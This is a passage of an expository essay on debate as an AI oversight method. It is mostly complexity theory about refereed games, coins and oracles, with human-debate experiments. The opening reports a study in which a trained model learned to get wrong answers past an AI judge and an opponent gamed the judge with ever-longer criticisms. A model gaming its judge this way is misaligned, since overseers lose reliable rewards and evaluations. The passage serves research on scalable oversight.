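A debater's desire to win is only useful if pointing out real flaws is the best way to win. In the prime debate it is the only way, because the judge decides by arithmetic and cannot be swayed, but a language model acting as judge can be. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the trained model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With an opponent that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the opponent and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But in early runs without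 a word limit, the opponent wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost all problems, whether the solution was right or wrong, because the judge was impressed by length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but sometimes cut short a criticism that needed more space.

A debater may also be unable to learn a winning strategy even when one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the judge's rule from one verdict per debate, without ever seeing the correct answers. It constructs problems that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposed debaters cannot learn at all. This is a weakness of the zero-sum game as a training method, but it is hard to see how cooperation could replace the game as a safeguard. The cooperating debaters in the model both already want the right answer,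 and debate is meant for systems that we cannot assume want it.

### A toy test with handwritten digits

In Irving and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, an honest player and a liar take turns revealing pixels to the judge. The researchers ran it with four pixels and with six, and averaged the debate results over which player moved first.

| Who chose the pixels | What counts as success | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
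|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The judge picks the true digit out of ten | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debaters, with the lie left open | The judge picks the true digit out of ten | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debaters, with the lie fixed in advance | The judge rates the true digit above the one named lie | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The first two rows measure the same thing, so they can be compared directly. Although a liar chose half of the pixels in the debate, the judge did better than with random pixels, by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. Irving and colleagues suppose this is because an image contains more pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie.

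In the third row the judge has to compare only two digits in each game, but the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The liar could therefore still use whichever lie worked best on that image, though it could no longer wait to see the pixels before choosing one. This is the same change of order as in the game with x and y, and with four pixels it raised the honest player's win rate by 25.5 percentage points.

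The order of play mattered too. With four pixels and a liar who did not have to commit to a lie in advance, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first, which was hardly better than the result with randomly chosen pixels.

The players were not trained debaters but a search program that chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the actual judge. This comes closer to the perfect play of the theorems than training probably would. The judge lacked information, whereas the polynomial-time judge in the theorems lacks computing time. The experiment shows that two opponents can select better evidence than chance does. But because it had no version in which one player chose all the pixels, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from their opposition and how much from having an honest player choose half of the evidence.

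The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. If the digit was a 5 and the liar called it an 8, the honest player could see the gap where an 8 has an extra stroke but could not reveal it.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the debaters can talk. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal only one pixel during the debate, but that is enough to keep the players honest about many statements. If Alice falsely says that a spot is green, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he leaves it covered, he has in effect admitted that she is right, and the judge can believe her without checking. The team played this game only informally, and the honest player usually won.

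## Why a judge who asks no secret questions gains little from coins

Alice and Bob can settle every problem in PSPACE before a judge who tosses no coins. They still can't settle any problem outside PSPACE if the judge tosses coins openly during the debate or privately when deciding the verdict, as long as the judge asks no secret questions. In debates with only a few turns, coins may help, but no more than about one extra turn would.

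### Visible coins

A visible coin toss works like a move that neither debater makes. Suppose Alice picks a bit x and wins if it differs from a second bit y. She always loses if Bob picks y after her, but she wins half the time if a coin toss sets y after her.

In the tree of all possible debates, a position is therefore worth the largest value among its continuations if Alice moves next, the smallest if Bob does, and the average if a coin decides. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (He and Thielscher, 2026) uses the same rule to solve games such as noughts and crosses with chance added.

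The value of the opening position is the highest probability of winning that Alice can guarantee, whatever Bob does. *How fast can a parent estimate the value of their children?* (2026) calls the tree of positions an "expectiminimax tree" when all chance outcomes are equally likely, as they are with fair coins.

A computer can evaluate this tree in polynomial memory, one branch at a time, as it does for Go. The averages don't need many digits, so they fit in polynomial memory too. If the judge tosses at most 100 coins in a debate, every value in the tree is a whole number divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so 101 binary digits are enough to store it.

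Debates with visible coins can therefore decide only problems in PSPACE. They can decide all of those problems, since the judge can ignore the coins. The catalogue entry *SAPTIME* credits this result to Papadimitriou's 1983 work on games against nature, in which coin tosses replace Bob. So the class is PSPACE whether Alice plays against Bob, coin tosses or both.

This upper limit holds even if a true claim is only slightly more likely to win than a false one, because the computer finds the exact value of the opening position.

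Visible coins can even make the judge less reliable, as they do when they replace Bob in the halving debate.

### Hidden coins and a silent judge

Hidden coins might help a judge more than visible ones, because the debaters cannot adapt to coins they never see. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz study a judge who tosses hidden coins but stays silent. The judge reads the debate, tosses as many coins as time allows, and announces a winner.

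Because the judge is silent, the debaters learn nothing about the coins while they argue. For each complete transcript, Alice therefore has a fixed probability p of winning. A computer can find p by running the judge's program with every possible sequence of coin tosses, one after another, and counting how often it accepts. The count may take exponential time but needs little memory. The computer then evaluates the tree as before, except that a finished debate is worth p instead of 0 or 1.

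Demirci and colleagues prove that if the judge takes t steps, the whole calculation needs memory at most proportional to t, however many of those steps are coin tosses (their Theorem 23). For polynomial-time judges this gives exactly PSPACE (Corollary 2). The theorem also limits how much time the coins can save. With the halving method, a debate before a judge without coins takes about t² steps to settle any problem that needs memory t. A judge without coins can therefore replace a silent judge with coins by roughly squaring the time, for example from a thousand steps to on the order of a million.

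The result still holds if Bob may hide some of his messages from Alice. Demirci and colleagues compare this to a debate in which Alice is deaf and learns only what Bob chooses to write on a board. One can turn such a debate into an open one:

1. The debaters go through the public part first. Wherever Bob would have sent a hidden message, he sends a blank sign.
2. After Alice's last statement, Bob reveals what the hidden messages were.
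3. The judge puts them back in their places and decides as before.

Alice's statements cannot depend on messages she has not seen, so it makes no difference whether Bob chooses those messages early or late. Nothing is hidden in the new debate, so the calculation for open debates applies.

This extension depends on the debatable assumption that the debaters do not toss coins themselves. Suppose Bob writes down a hidden bit and Alice wins if she guesses it. Real players would each win about half the time. But if Alice must follow a fixed strategy, some bit beats it, and the definition counts that as a win for Bob, as if he could foresee her guess. Feigenbaum considers it essential that debaters with private information be allowed to randomise. The objection does not affect debates in which the debaters take turns and send no hidden messages, because some fixed strategy is always optimal in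 those debates.

Being able to ask secret questions matters more to a judge's power than being able to toss coins. A judge who can ask each debater secret questions can decide every problem in EXP. Coins don't help a judge who asks no secret questions if only the judge's time is limited, but they seem to help if memory is limited too.

### What coins are worth in a short debate

A polynomial running time is still polynomial when squared, so these theorems don't rule out a small advantage from coins. That advantage can be seen when the number of turns is fixed.

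The simplest case is a judge who hears no debate. With coins, such a judge can solve the problems in BPP, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Sipser showed in 1983 that BPP lies inside the polynomial hierarchy, and Gács showed that it lies in the second level, which corresponds to debates of two turns. Lautemann then found a much shorter proof. Lance Fortnow presents it in *Lautemann's Beautiful Proof* (Computational Complexity, 2025) as a single formula of the form "there are strings such that for every string …", which one can read as a debate.

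Suppose the judge has a program that tosses 10 coins and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/16. There are 1,024 possible sequences of tosses. If Alice's claim is true, the program rejects it on at most 64 of them, and if it is false, the program accepts it on at most 64. The debate replaces the coins as follows:

1. Alice names three strings of 10 bits.
2. Bob, who has seen them, names one string of 10 bits.
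3. The judge combines Bob's string with each of Alice's in turn, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ, and runs the program with each of the three results in place of coin tosses.
4. Alice wins if at least one of the three runs accepts.

If the claim is true, Alice can find three strings such that at least one works against each of Bob's possible replies. If she picks the three at random, each fails against any given string of Bob's with probability at most 1/16, so all three fail with probability at most 1/16³, or 1 in 4,096. Bob has 1,024 strings to choose from, so the probability that any of them beats all three of hers is at most 1,024/4,096, or 1/4. At least three quarters of all possible triples therefore win for Alice.

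If the claim is false, each of Alice's strings succeeds against at most 64 of Bob's. Her three strings together succeed against at most 192, which leaves Bob at least 832 winning replies.

The program's error has to be small for both counts to work. With an error of 1/3, Alice would need seven strings, because 3⁷ is the first power of 3 above 1,024. But if the claim is false, each of her strings could still work against 341 of Bob's, so seven might cover all his replies. The judge can avoid this by having the program repeat its calculation and take the majority answer. In *Lecture Notes 17*, Bun (2023) proves the general case, with m coins and an error of 2⁻ⁿ. Alice then names 2m/n strings, which is enough once n is large.

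The same exchange can replace a silent judge's coins at the end of a longer debate. If Alice speaks last, she adds her strings to her final statement and Bob replies, which makes the debate one turn longer. If Bob speaks last, he adds strings meant to show that the judge's program mostly rejects, and Alice gets the extra turn.

The same method also works when the judge tosses visible coins at the start. Suppose that, in a proof with one exchange, the judge announces 10 coin tosses and Alice has to answer them. She has a convincing answer to all but at most 64 sequences of tosses if her claim is true, and to at most 64 if it is false. In the debate that replaces this proof, Bob first names three strings. Alice then names one string, combines it with each of Bob's, and answers the three resulting sequences. All three answers must convince the judge. By the same counts as before, with the roles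 exchanged, at least 832 strings work for Alice if her claim is true, and Bob can choose his strings so that none work if it is false. The whole batch of coins therefore gives the judge no more power than one turn by Bob would.

Fortnow mentions that later work by Nisan and Wigderson gives another way to prove the same result. Alice writes out the table of a function that she says is hard for small circuits, and Bob can refute her by presenting a small circuit that does well on it. If the function is hard, it yields a pseudorandom generator that can replace the judge's coins. Alice can always find a suitable function because almost all functions are hard.

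If BPP equals P, as most theorists conjecture, a judge could remove the coins from a verdict without adding even one turn to the debate.

### Drawing the verdict by lot

A judge may also want coins to express doubt. Suppose that after a debate the judge is 70% convinced by Alice. The judge could give her 0.7 points, or could randomize the verdict so that she gets one point with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. Her average score from the random verdict is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, the same as before, and the two match for every other probability too. A risk-neutral debater, who cares only about the average score, will therefore choose the same arguments under both schemes.

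A judge who always picks the more convincing side gives debaters different incentives from one who holds a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals how convinced the judge is by it. Irving and colleagues observe that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, because a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one. Suppose Alice's safest argument would leave the judge 40% convinced, while a misleading one would leave the judge either 60% or 10% convinced, with equal chances. If the more convincing side always wins, the safe argument always loses and the misleading one wins half the time. With a lottery, the safe argument wins 40% of the time and the misleading one wins 35% of the time, the average of 60% and 10%. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores to discourage such gambles, but they say it is unclear how to ask people for smooth scores. A judge whose verdicts are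 naturally noisy may provide the same incentive without giving a score, as long as a side's chance of winning rises with how convincing the judge finds it.

If debaters are not risk-neutral, the two schemes give them different incentives. Economists face the same problem when they pay people for honest forecasts. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that the usual graded payments reward honesty only if the forecaster is risk-neutral. Paying with a lottery for a fixed prize avoids that assumption, but the prize must be worth the same to the forecaster however the predicted event turns out.

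The same reasoning applies to debaters. Suppose a cautious debater values a payment of p points at √p and must choose between two arguments. The safe one will leave the judge 50% convinced, while the risky one is equally likely to leave the judge 90% or 15% convinced. Under a lottery, the debater prefers the risky argument because its average is higher, at 52.5%. With graded payments, the debater prefers the safe argument, because √0.5 is about 0.71 while the average of √0.9 and √0.15 is only about 0.67. Economists disagree about how well the lottery works with people, who do not always treat a chance of a chance as a single probability.

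A win or a loss in the lottery gives less information than a graded score. If the judge is always 70% convinced, one graded score shows this, but the share of wins in 100 lotteries will typically be off by four or five percentage points. The lottery is also a poor way to decide a single important question, because a judge who is 90% sure that a claim is false will still accept it one time in ten. It also doesn't let the judge decide any more questions than before, since the silent-judge theorem already covers coins tossed after the debate.

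### Coins supplied by the debaters

In Lautemann's debate, the honest side will probably win if it chooses its strings at random. A reader's comment below Fortnow's post turns this into a simpler game, in which Alice and Bob each name one string at the same time. The judge tosses no coins, but combines the two strings and runs the program once. With the 10-coin program, if the claim is true and Alice picks her string at random, she wins with probability at least 15/16 whatever Bob sends. If the claim is false, Bob can pick his string at random and win with at least the same probability, whatever Alice sends. The comment also explains where Lautemann's proof comes from. Alice's three strings in that proof are a small sample of her random strategy, and Bob may inspect the sample before he replies.

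Two opposed debaters can likewise supply single visible coins. Each sends the judge one bit, and the result is 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ. If Alice chooses her bit by a fair toss, the result is fair whether Bob sends 0 or 1, and the same holds if Bob tosses fairly, so only one of them needs to. Suppose Alice's chance of winning the rest of the debate is 80% after a 0 and 40% after a 1. She can guarantee herself the average, 60%, by tossing fairly, and Bob can prevent her from getting more by doing the same. The exchange therefore gives Alice the same chance of winning as a coin tossed by the judge.

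Both bits must be fixed before either debater sees the other's, or the one who sends last can choose the result. The judge can collect both bits before showing either. If no one is trusted to do this, the debaters can use cryptography. *Tyche* (2024) describes a two-party lottery in which each party first publishes a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, and then opens it. A party that refuses to open its commitment loses automatically, since otherwise it could wait for the other's bit and back out whenever the result was unfavourable. These commitments rely on limits to the parties' computing power, so they would not be safe with the debaters in the theorems, whose computing power is unlimited.

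The method also needs fair tosses. Suppose both debaters have coins that land heads 60% of the time. If Alice tosses hers honestly, Bob can get the result he wants 60% of the time by always sending the same bit. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) gives a remedy that works if the biases are known. In this example, the judge has the debaters toss repeatedly and gives 6 points when the tosses differ, −4 when both are heads and −9 when both are tails. If Alice tosses honestly and Bob sends heads, the average score is 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 6 = 0. If he sends tails, it is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−9) = 0. By symmetry, Alice cannot shift the average if Bob is honest. The judge keeps a running total of the scores, stops when the sum of their squares reaches a fixed large limit, and uses the sign of the total as the coin. The total follows nearly the same bell curve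 around zero whatever the dishonest side does, so the sign is very nearly fair.

No such scheme survives collusion. If Alice and Bob agree on their bits beforehand, they can fix every toss.

In theory, simultaneous messages can do more than imitate coins. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues studied games in which two players each choose one of exponentially many options at the same time, and a small circuit determines the payoff. Their paper *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* (2005) reports that finding the exact value of such a game is as hard as any problem in EXP. Finding it to within a fixed margin of error is much easier, and a two-turn debate is enough to check that the value is high when the only alternative is that it is clearly lower. A judge who decides by playing the game a feasible number of times can detect only a difference of that size.

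## Secret random questions put to each debater

Hidden coins add little to a judge who stays silent until the verdict. They seem to add much more if the judge uses them to question Alice and Bob separately, so that neither debater hears the questions put to the other. Theorists call this arrangement a refereed game. It goes back to *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990), which compares it to a court where two lawyers know every detail of a case and the judge has little time. The rules are as follows:

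- The judge works in polynomial time and tosses hidden coins.
- The judge exchanges messages with Alice on one private channel and with Bob on another. The debaters cannot listen in on each other, but the judge may pass on anything.
- If the claim is true, Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob has a strategy that holds Alice's chance to at most 1/3.

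Feige and colleagues left open whether private channels let the judge decide anything outside PSPACE. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that refereed games can decide only problems in EXP, and Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that they can decide all of them. Private channels therefore give the judge more power than an open debate if PSPACE is smaller than EXP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

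### Answering without knowing the other question

Suppose the judge asks Alice and Bob each to name 1 or 2. If both name 1, Alice wins. If both name 2, the judge tosses a coin to pick the winner. If they name different numbers, Bob wins.

In an open debate, the result depends on who speaks first. If Alice speaks first, Bob names the other number and she always loses. If Bob speaks first, he names 2, Alice matches him, and she wins half the time. On private channels, neither can react to the other, and Alice's best plan is to name 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. She then wins 1/3 of the time whichever number Bob names, since her chance of winning if he names 2 is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Bob can hold her to 1/3 by using the same probabilities.

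Game theorists call a plan of this kind a mixed strategy and say that the players have imperfect information. In an open debate, a computer can evaluate the tree of possible debates one branch at a time, because Alice can choose the best answer at each position separately. This method fails in a refereed game, where Alice may be unable to tell a thousand positions apart because they differ only in what the judge has asked Bob. She needs one plan for all of them, and an answer that works well when Bob is asked one question may work badly when he is asked another.

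### Why the judge cannot get beyond EXP

Alice's problem in the small game is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear conditions. Let p be the probability that she names 1, and let v be the chance of winning that she can guarantee. Because Bob might name 1, v can be at most p, and because he might name 2, it can also be at most (1 − p)/2. The largest possible v is 1/3, at p = 1/3.

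Larger games need only one variable for each yes-or-no question the judge can ask Alice, because her chance of winning depends only on how often she says "yes" to each. If there are 1,024 possible questions, 1,024 numbers are enough. Giving each fixed strategy its own probability would take far more, because a fixed strategy is a list of 1,024 answers and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such lists, more than 10³⁰⁸.

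The same saving works over several rounds. Each record of the questions Alice has received and the answers she has given has a weight, equal to the product of the probabilities with which she chose those answers. When a new question arrives, the weights of her possible replies must add up to the weight of the record so far, which is a linear condition. The probability of a complete game is the probability of the judge's coin tosses, times Alice's weight, times Bob's weight. Against a fixed strategy of Bob's, Alice's chance of winning is therefore linear in her weights. Duality, a standard property of linear programmes, turns the requirement that her strategy work whatever Bob does into further linear conditions.

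Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. A refereed game has exponentially many positions, so the calculation takes exponential time. The algorithm gives the exact value of the game, so it works even if true claims are only slightly more likely to win than false ones.

The algorithm requires both debaters to remember all their earlier questions and answers. Koller and Megiddo showed that without this condition the problem becomes NP-hard in the size of the tree. A judge who questions forgetful copies of a debater can decide any problem in NEXP.

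### How private questions reach EXP

For the other direction, suppose a computer runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps on 2¹⁰⁰ memory cells. Alice claims that it accepts, and Bob denies it. The whole run forms a table with one row for each moment and one column for each cell. In the halving debate for PSPACE, Alice wrote out the middle row in full. Here a row has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so the judge needs a way to ask for only a few numbers and learn from them whether Alice and Bob agree about a row.

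Polynomials provide one. As in the sum-check protocol, a row of four cells containing 0, 1, 1 and 1 can be stored in the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂,

whose values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are the contents of the cells. Different rows give different polynomials, and these differ at most points outside the row as well. A row of 2¹⁰⁰ cells needs a polynomial in 100 variables.

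The judge then gives one debater a whole line or curve and the other a single point on it. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, use this device in a protocol that builds on Feige and Kilian's. With the prime 101, it works like this:

1. The judge secretly picks a random line, for example the points (s + 2, 3s + 1), and asks Alice for a formula that gives the value of g at every point on it. The correct formula is −3s² − 3s + 1.
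2. The judge secretly picks a value of s, say 4, and asks Bob for the value of g at the point (6, 13), without telling him the line. The correct value is 6 + 13 − 78 = −59, which counts as 42.
3. The judge puts s = 4 into Alice's formula and compares the result with Bob's number.

If Alice's formula gives the same number as Bob, that number is correct, because one of the debaters is honest. Alice's whole formula is then almost certainly correct. A false formula of degree 2 agrees with the true one for at most two of the 101 values of s, and Alice does not know which value the judge will use. If she knew it was 4, she could send the false formula s² + 26, which also gives 42 at s = 4.

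One can now prove that private questions reach EXP by combining this test with the halving method:

1. The judge knows the first row of the table, which contains the input. Alice and Bob disagree about the last row. The judge tests the middle row with a fresh random line and point.
2. If the answers agree, the judge continues with the later half of the run, and otherwise with the earlier half. After 100 tests there are two neighbouring rows such that the debaters agree about the earlier one and disagree about the later one at some known point.
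3. The judge tells both debaters this point. The polynomial's value there is a weighted sum of the 2¹⁰⁰ cells in the row, with weights that the judge can compute. Alice splits her value into the contributions of the two halves of the row, and Bob picks the half he disputes, as in the prime-counting debate. After 100 rounds Alice has committed herself to the contents of one cell.
4. The contents of that cell depend on three cells in the row above, and Bob states what they contain. To check him, the judge secretly picks a new point on the line that Alice described for that row, draws a curve through this point and the three cells, and asks Bob for a formula along the curve. The formula must match what he said about the cells, and at the secret point it must match Alice's formula.
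5. The judge applies the computer's rule to the three cells. Alice wins if her cell is right or if Bob failed the check, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice is lying, her formula for the earlier row is almost certainly correct, because it passed the test. Bob can always dispute a false half, so she ends up committed to a false cell, and Bob, who is honest, passes his check. If Bob is lying, Alice's cell is correct, and he can avoid losing only by misreporting the row above. His false formula would have to be right at a point he can't identify, because he has never seen Alice's line.

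With a prime of about 10¹², a lying Alice has at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of passing any of the 100 tests with a false formula. A lying Bob's chance is even smaller. So the judge is much more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, even though the table has 2²⁰⁰ entries.

### Fewer rounds

Feige and Kilian also showed that one round of private questions, in which the judge asks each debater one question and gets one answer, decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. Open debate needs many rounds to do the same, so private questions can save rounds even if they do not let the judge decide anything new.

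The results of Kol and Raz help explain why one round can handle PSPACE but may not handle EXP. They consider a calculation by a circuit with s gates arranged in d layers. With r rounds, the messages need roughly d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a power of log s. Problems in PSPACE have circuits that may be exponentially large but are only polynomially deep, so one round with messages of polynomial length is enough. For EXP, the circuits may also be exponentially deep, so this method needs a number of rounds that grows with the length of the question. Two or three rounds would still handle only polynomial depth.

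But that limit applies to only one method, and a better one might exist. For any fixed number of rounds above one, theorists know only that the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE and none outside EXP. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists every fixed number of turns from three up as an open case, counting a question and its answer as two turns.

Debate is much weaker when the debaters each make a single statement simultaneously and answer no questions. This form of debate corresponds to a class called S₂P. A problem is in S₂P if there is a judge without coins for whom the debater defending the correct answer always has one statement that beats anything the other might say. Fortnow and colleagues proved that estimating the value of such a simultaneous game to within a fixed margin is exactly as hard as the version of S₂P in which some inputs may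 be excluded beforehand. A randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can solve any problem in S₂P, so the class lies low in the polynomial hierarchy.

The *RG(2)* entry in the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, gives only a lower bound of S₂P and an upper bound of PSPACE for a judge who tosses coins after hearing the statements. But Alice and Bob can supply those coins by each adding a random string to their statement. This leaves the value of the game unchanged, so the result of Fortnow and colleagues applies and the class is S₂P.

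These limits on short games apply only if there is a fixed gap between Alice's chance of winning when her claim is true and her chance when it is false. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) also studied games without a fixed gap, in which Alice wins with probability at least 1/2 if her claim is true and less than 1/2, by any margin, if it is false.

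| Exchange with the debaters | With a fixed gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous statement each | S₂P | EXP |
| One round of private questions | PSPACE | EXP |
| A fixed number of rounds above one | Between PSPACE and EXP | EXP |
| Polynomially many rounds | EXP | EXP |

The last column is of little use to a judge because the difference between the two probabilities may be too small to notice, as in games against nature. The extra rounds in Feige and Kilian's theorem make the difference large enough to notice.

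### Removing the coin, the channel and the questions

A refereed game differs from an ordinary debate in several ways. Changing one feature at a time shows which ones the judge needs to reach EXP.

| Change to the refereed game | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|
| No change | EXP |
| Both debaters hear every question and answer | PSPACE |
| Both debaters see the judge's coins | PSPACE |
| The judge finishes with Alice before turning to Bob | PSPACE |
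| The judge says nothing to either debater | S₂P |
| The judge has no coins, but the debaters do | EXP |
| Coins replace Bob | PSPACE |

Suppose the judge keeps the coins hidden but asks every question openly. Both debaters then learn whatever the questions reveal about the coins. Feige and colleagues proved that this judge can decide only problems in PSPACE. For each complete record of the debate, a computer counts the coin sequences that would have led the judge to ask exactly those questions and then declare Alice the winner. It then evaluates the debate tree as it would for other open debates, except that it adds the counts where the judge asks a question.

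The proof assumes that the lying side sees the honest side's message before choosing its own. If the honest side were known always to speak last, the judge could decide any problem, because the honest side could choose a bit that, combined with the liar's bit, gives the right answer. In a debate, the order of speaking depends on the debaters' names and not on who is honest, so this trick is unavailable and the calculation works for either order. If both debaters answer openly at the same moment, the best play is again a mixed strategy, but a small sample from each debater's strategy approximates it well enough to keep the calculation in polynomial memory.

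The power also drops to PSPACE if the debaters see the coins. In *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, Gutoski and Wu contrast this with single-prover proofs, where Goldwasser and Sipser showed that hiding the coins doesn't let the verifier decide any more problems. With two debaters, visible and hidden coins are equally powerful only if PSPACE equals EXP.

When there is only one prover, the verifier can hide only its coins, and the prover can overcome this by showing that it would succeed on a large share of them. With two debaters, the judge can also hide from Alice what it asked Bob and what he answered. In the test with lines and points, a false formula is risky for Alice because she does not know at which point the judge will compare it with Bob's answer.

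Gutoski and Wu also studied a judge who finishes questioning Alice before starting with Bob. This judge has hidden coins and private channels and may use Alice's answers to choose Bob's questions, but can decide only problems in PSPACE. In the proof for EXP, the judge has to go back and forth between Alice and Bob, because each comparison of their answers determines which row the judge asks them both about next.

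If a judge with private channels to Alice and Bob asks nothing and passes nothing on, neither debater learns anything during the game. Any number of statements from each is then equivalent to one long simultaneous statement, which gives only S₂P. In an open debate, a silent judge reaches PSPACE because the debaters can answer each other.

The judge does not need coins if the debaters toss their own. Before the questions begin, Alice and Bob each send the judge a long string of bits on their private channels. The judge combines the strings in the same way as coins supplied by the debaters in an open debate, but keeps the result secret from them. The result is random because the honest debater's tosses are fair, so the liar faces exactly the same uncertainty as before. A judge without coins can therefore still decide every problem in EXP.

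So the judge needs unpredictable questions, but the unpredictability does not have to come from the judge.

In open debate, coin tosses can replace the opponent, Bob, without reducing the class of problems below PSPACE, although the game may have to change. Feigenbaum listed as open whether a random player could also replace one side in games with imperfect information. In refereed games with a gap, this would bring the judge back to PSPACE, because the judge could toss the random player's coins itself, leaving an ordinary interactive proof with Alice as the only prover. The judge therefore seems to need both a strategic opponent and hidden coins to go beyond PSPACE.

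### What happens when the judge relies on human judgement

Complexity theorists call a black box like human judgement an oracle, and they let every party consult it. If the judge is human, it therefore matters whether refereed games can still decide every problem in EXP when the computation includes calls to an oracle.

The Complexity Zoo's entry *RG* suggests that refereed games may not equal EXP relative to every oracle. It states that they stay within EXP relative to any oracle, but describes the equality of the two classes as "unrelativized". Two works on quantum complexity theory, *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) and *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, seem to support this. Both attribute the lower bound to arithmetisation, the translation of formulas into polynomials. In the sum-check protocol, that translation fails with an oracle.

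By contrast, Aaronson and Wigderson state in *Algebrization* that the equality holds with every oracle, which they derive from Feige and Kilian's work. Their one condition is that the exponential-time computer may ask the oracle only questions of polynomial length. Without this limit the comparison would be unfair, because the computer could ask questions too long for the judge to write down.

The equality can still hold when the computer consults an oracle, even though the proof above uses polynomials. The polynomials encode the contents of the table, but not the rule that leads from one row to the next. With an oracle, a cell in the next row may depend on all the cells that hold the oracle question as well as on its neighbours. There are only polynomially many of these cells, so Bob can state them all and the judge can check them with one curve. The judge then asks the oracle the actual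 question. No one ever needs the oracle's answer to a meaningless question, such as its value at 57.

A judge who relies on human judgement can therefore use secret questions to decide every problem in EXP, at least in this model. A simple program can choose the lines and points and compare the answers, so a person needs to judge only the step at the end. The debaters have a much harder task, because they must know how a person would answer every question that arises in an exponentially long computation and do arithmetic on the whole table.

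The one-round result for PSPACE is less secure. In the protocol of Kol and Raz, the judge needs the value of the input's polynomial at one random point. If the input were a table of human answers, no person could understand a question about that value. The Zoo's entry on one-round games also calls their equality with PSPACE "unrelativized", and Aaronson and Wigderson's statement covers only games with many rounds. A human judge who wants to decide problems in PSPACE can instead use an ordinary open debate, which takes more rounds but needs no secrets.

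## Cross-examining separate copies of a debater

A judge who questions Alice and Bob privately can decide every problem in EXP. But each debater remembers its earlier answers, so a liar can keep later ones consistent with them. A witness who forgot every question after answering it could not do this. Unlike a human witness, a language model can be questioned this way, because the judge can put each question to a fresh copy started from a record that stops before the questioning began.

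In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed using such copies in debate. They had been running debates between people about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In free-form debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably find it, because dishonest debaters dodged questions. When new rules forced both sides to argue about one narrow claim at a time, the dishonest debaters began to shift the meaning of their words.

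### A word with two meanings

One of their examples is again about counting primes. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. Suppose she argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The first count is right. The second is right only if "between" includes 5, but then her total counts 5 twice.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes there? | Do the two counts add up to the primes up to 10? |
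|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, they count 5 twice |
| 5 is left out | No, only 7 | Yes |

If Bob disputes the second count, Alice says that 5 is included. If he disputes the addition, she says that 5 is left out. Either reply sounds fine to a judge who hears only that one.

Under the new rule, the organisers save a copy of Alice when she makes her argument. Before Bob decides what to dispute, he asks the copy whether 5 is included, and the copy does not know what he will do with the answer. If it says yes, he disputes the addition, and if it says no, he disputes the count. When Alice changes her story, he quotes the copy to the judge.

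The physics arguments contained too many vague phrases for Bob to ask Alice about each one in the open before choosing his target, as he could with a single vague word. "The displacement of the iceberg" could mean that of the ice alone or of the ice with the air inside it, and the judge had no time to read a definition of every term. The judge spends no time on questions to copies unless a debater quotes the answer. The rules of Barnes and colleagues limit questions and answers to 200 characters each and let a debater ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show.

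In an interview, Barnes told Filan (2021) that saved copies were one of the things that made debate look more promising, because they enforce a consistent story in a way that is impossible with people. The human experiments needed a substitute for copies. In one version, which the team had not tested, each debater has a partner who waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the earlier point and answers the same question. Alice's partner then tries to tell Bob's answer from his partner's, and a correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. A commenter objected that a blind guess is right half the time, so a debater who expects to lose should always make the accusation.

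(*Cross-examination* has a second meaning in this literature. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses it for pointing, where one debater writes out a computation and the other names the step to be checked. No copies are necessary for that.)

### How separate copies reach NEXP

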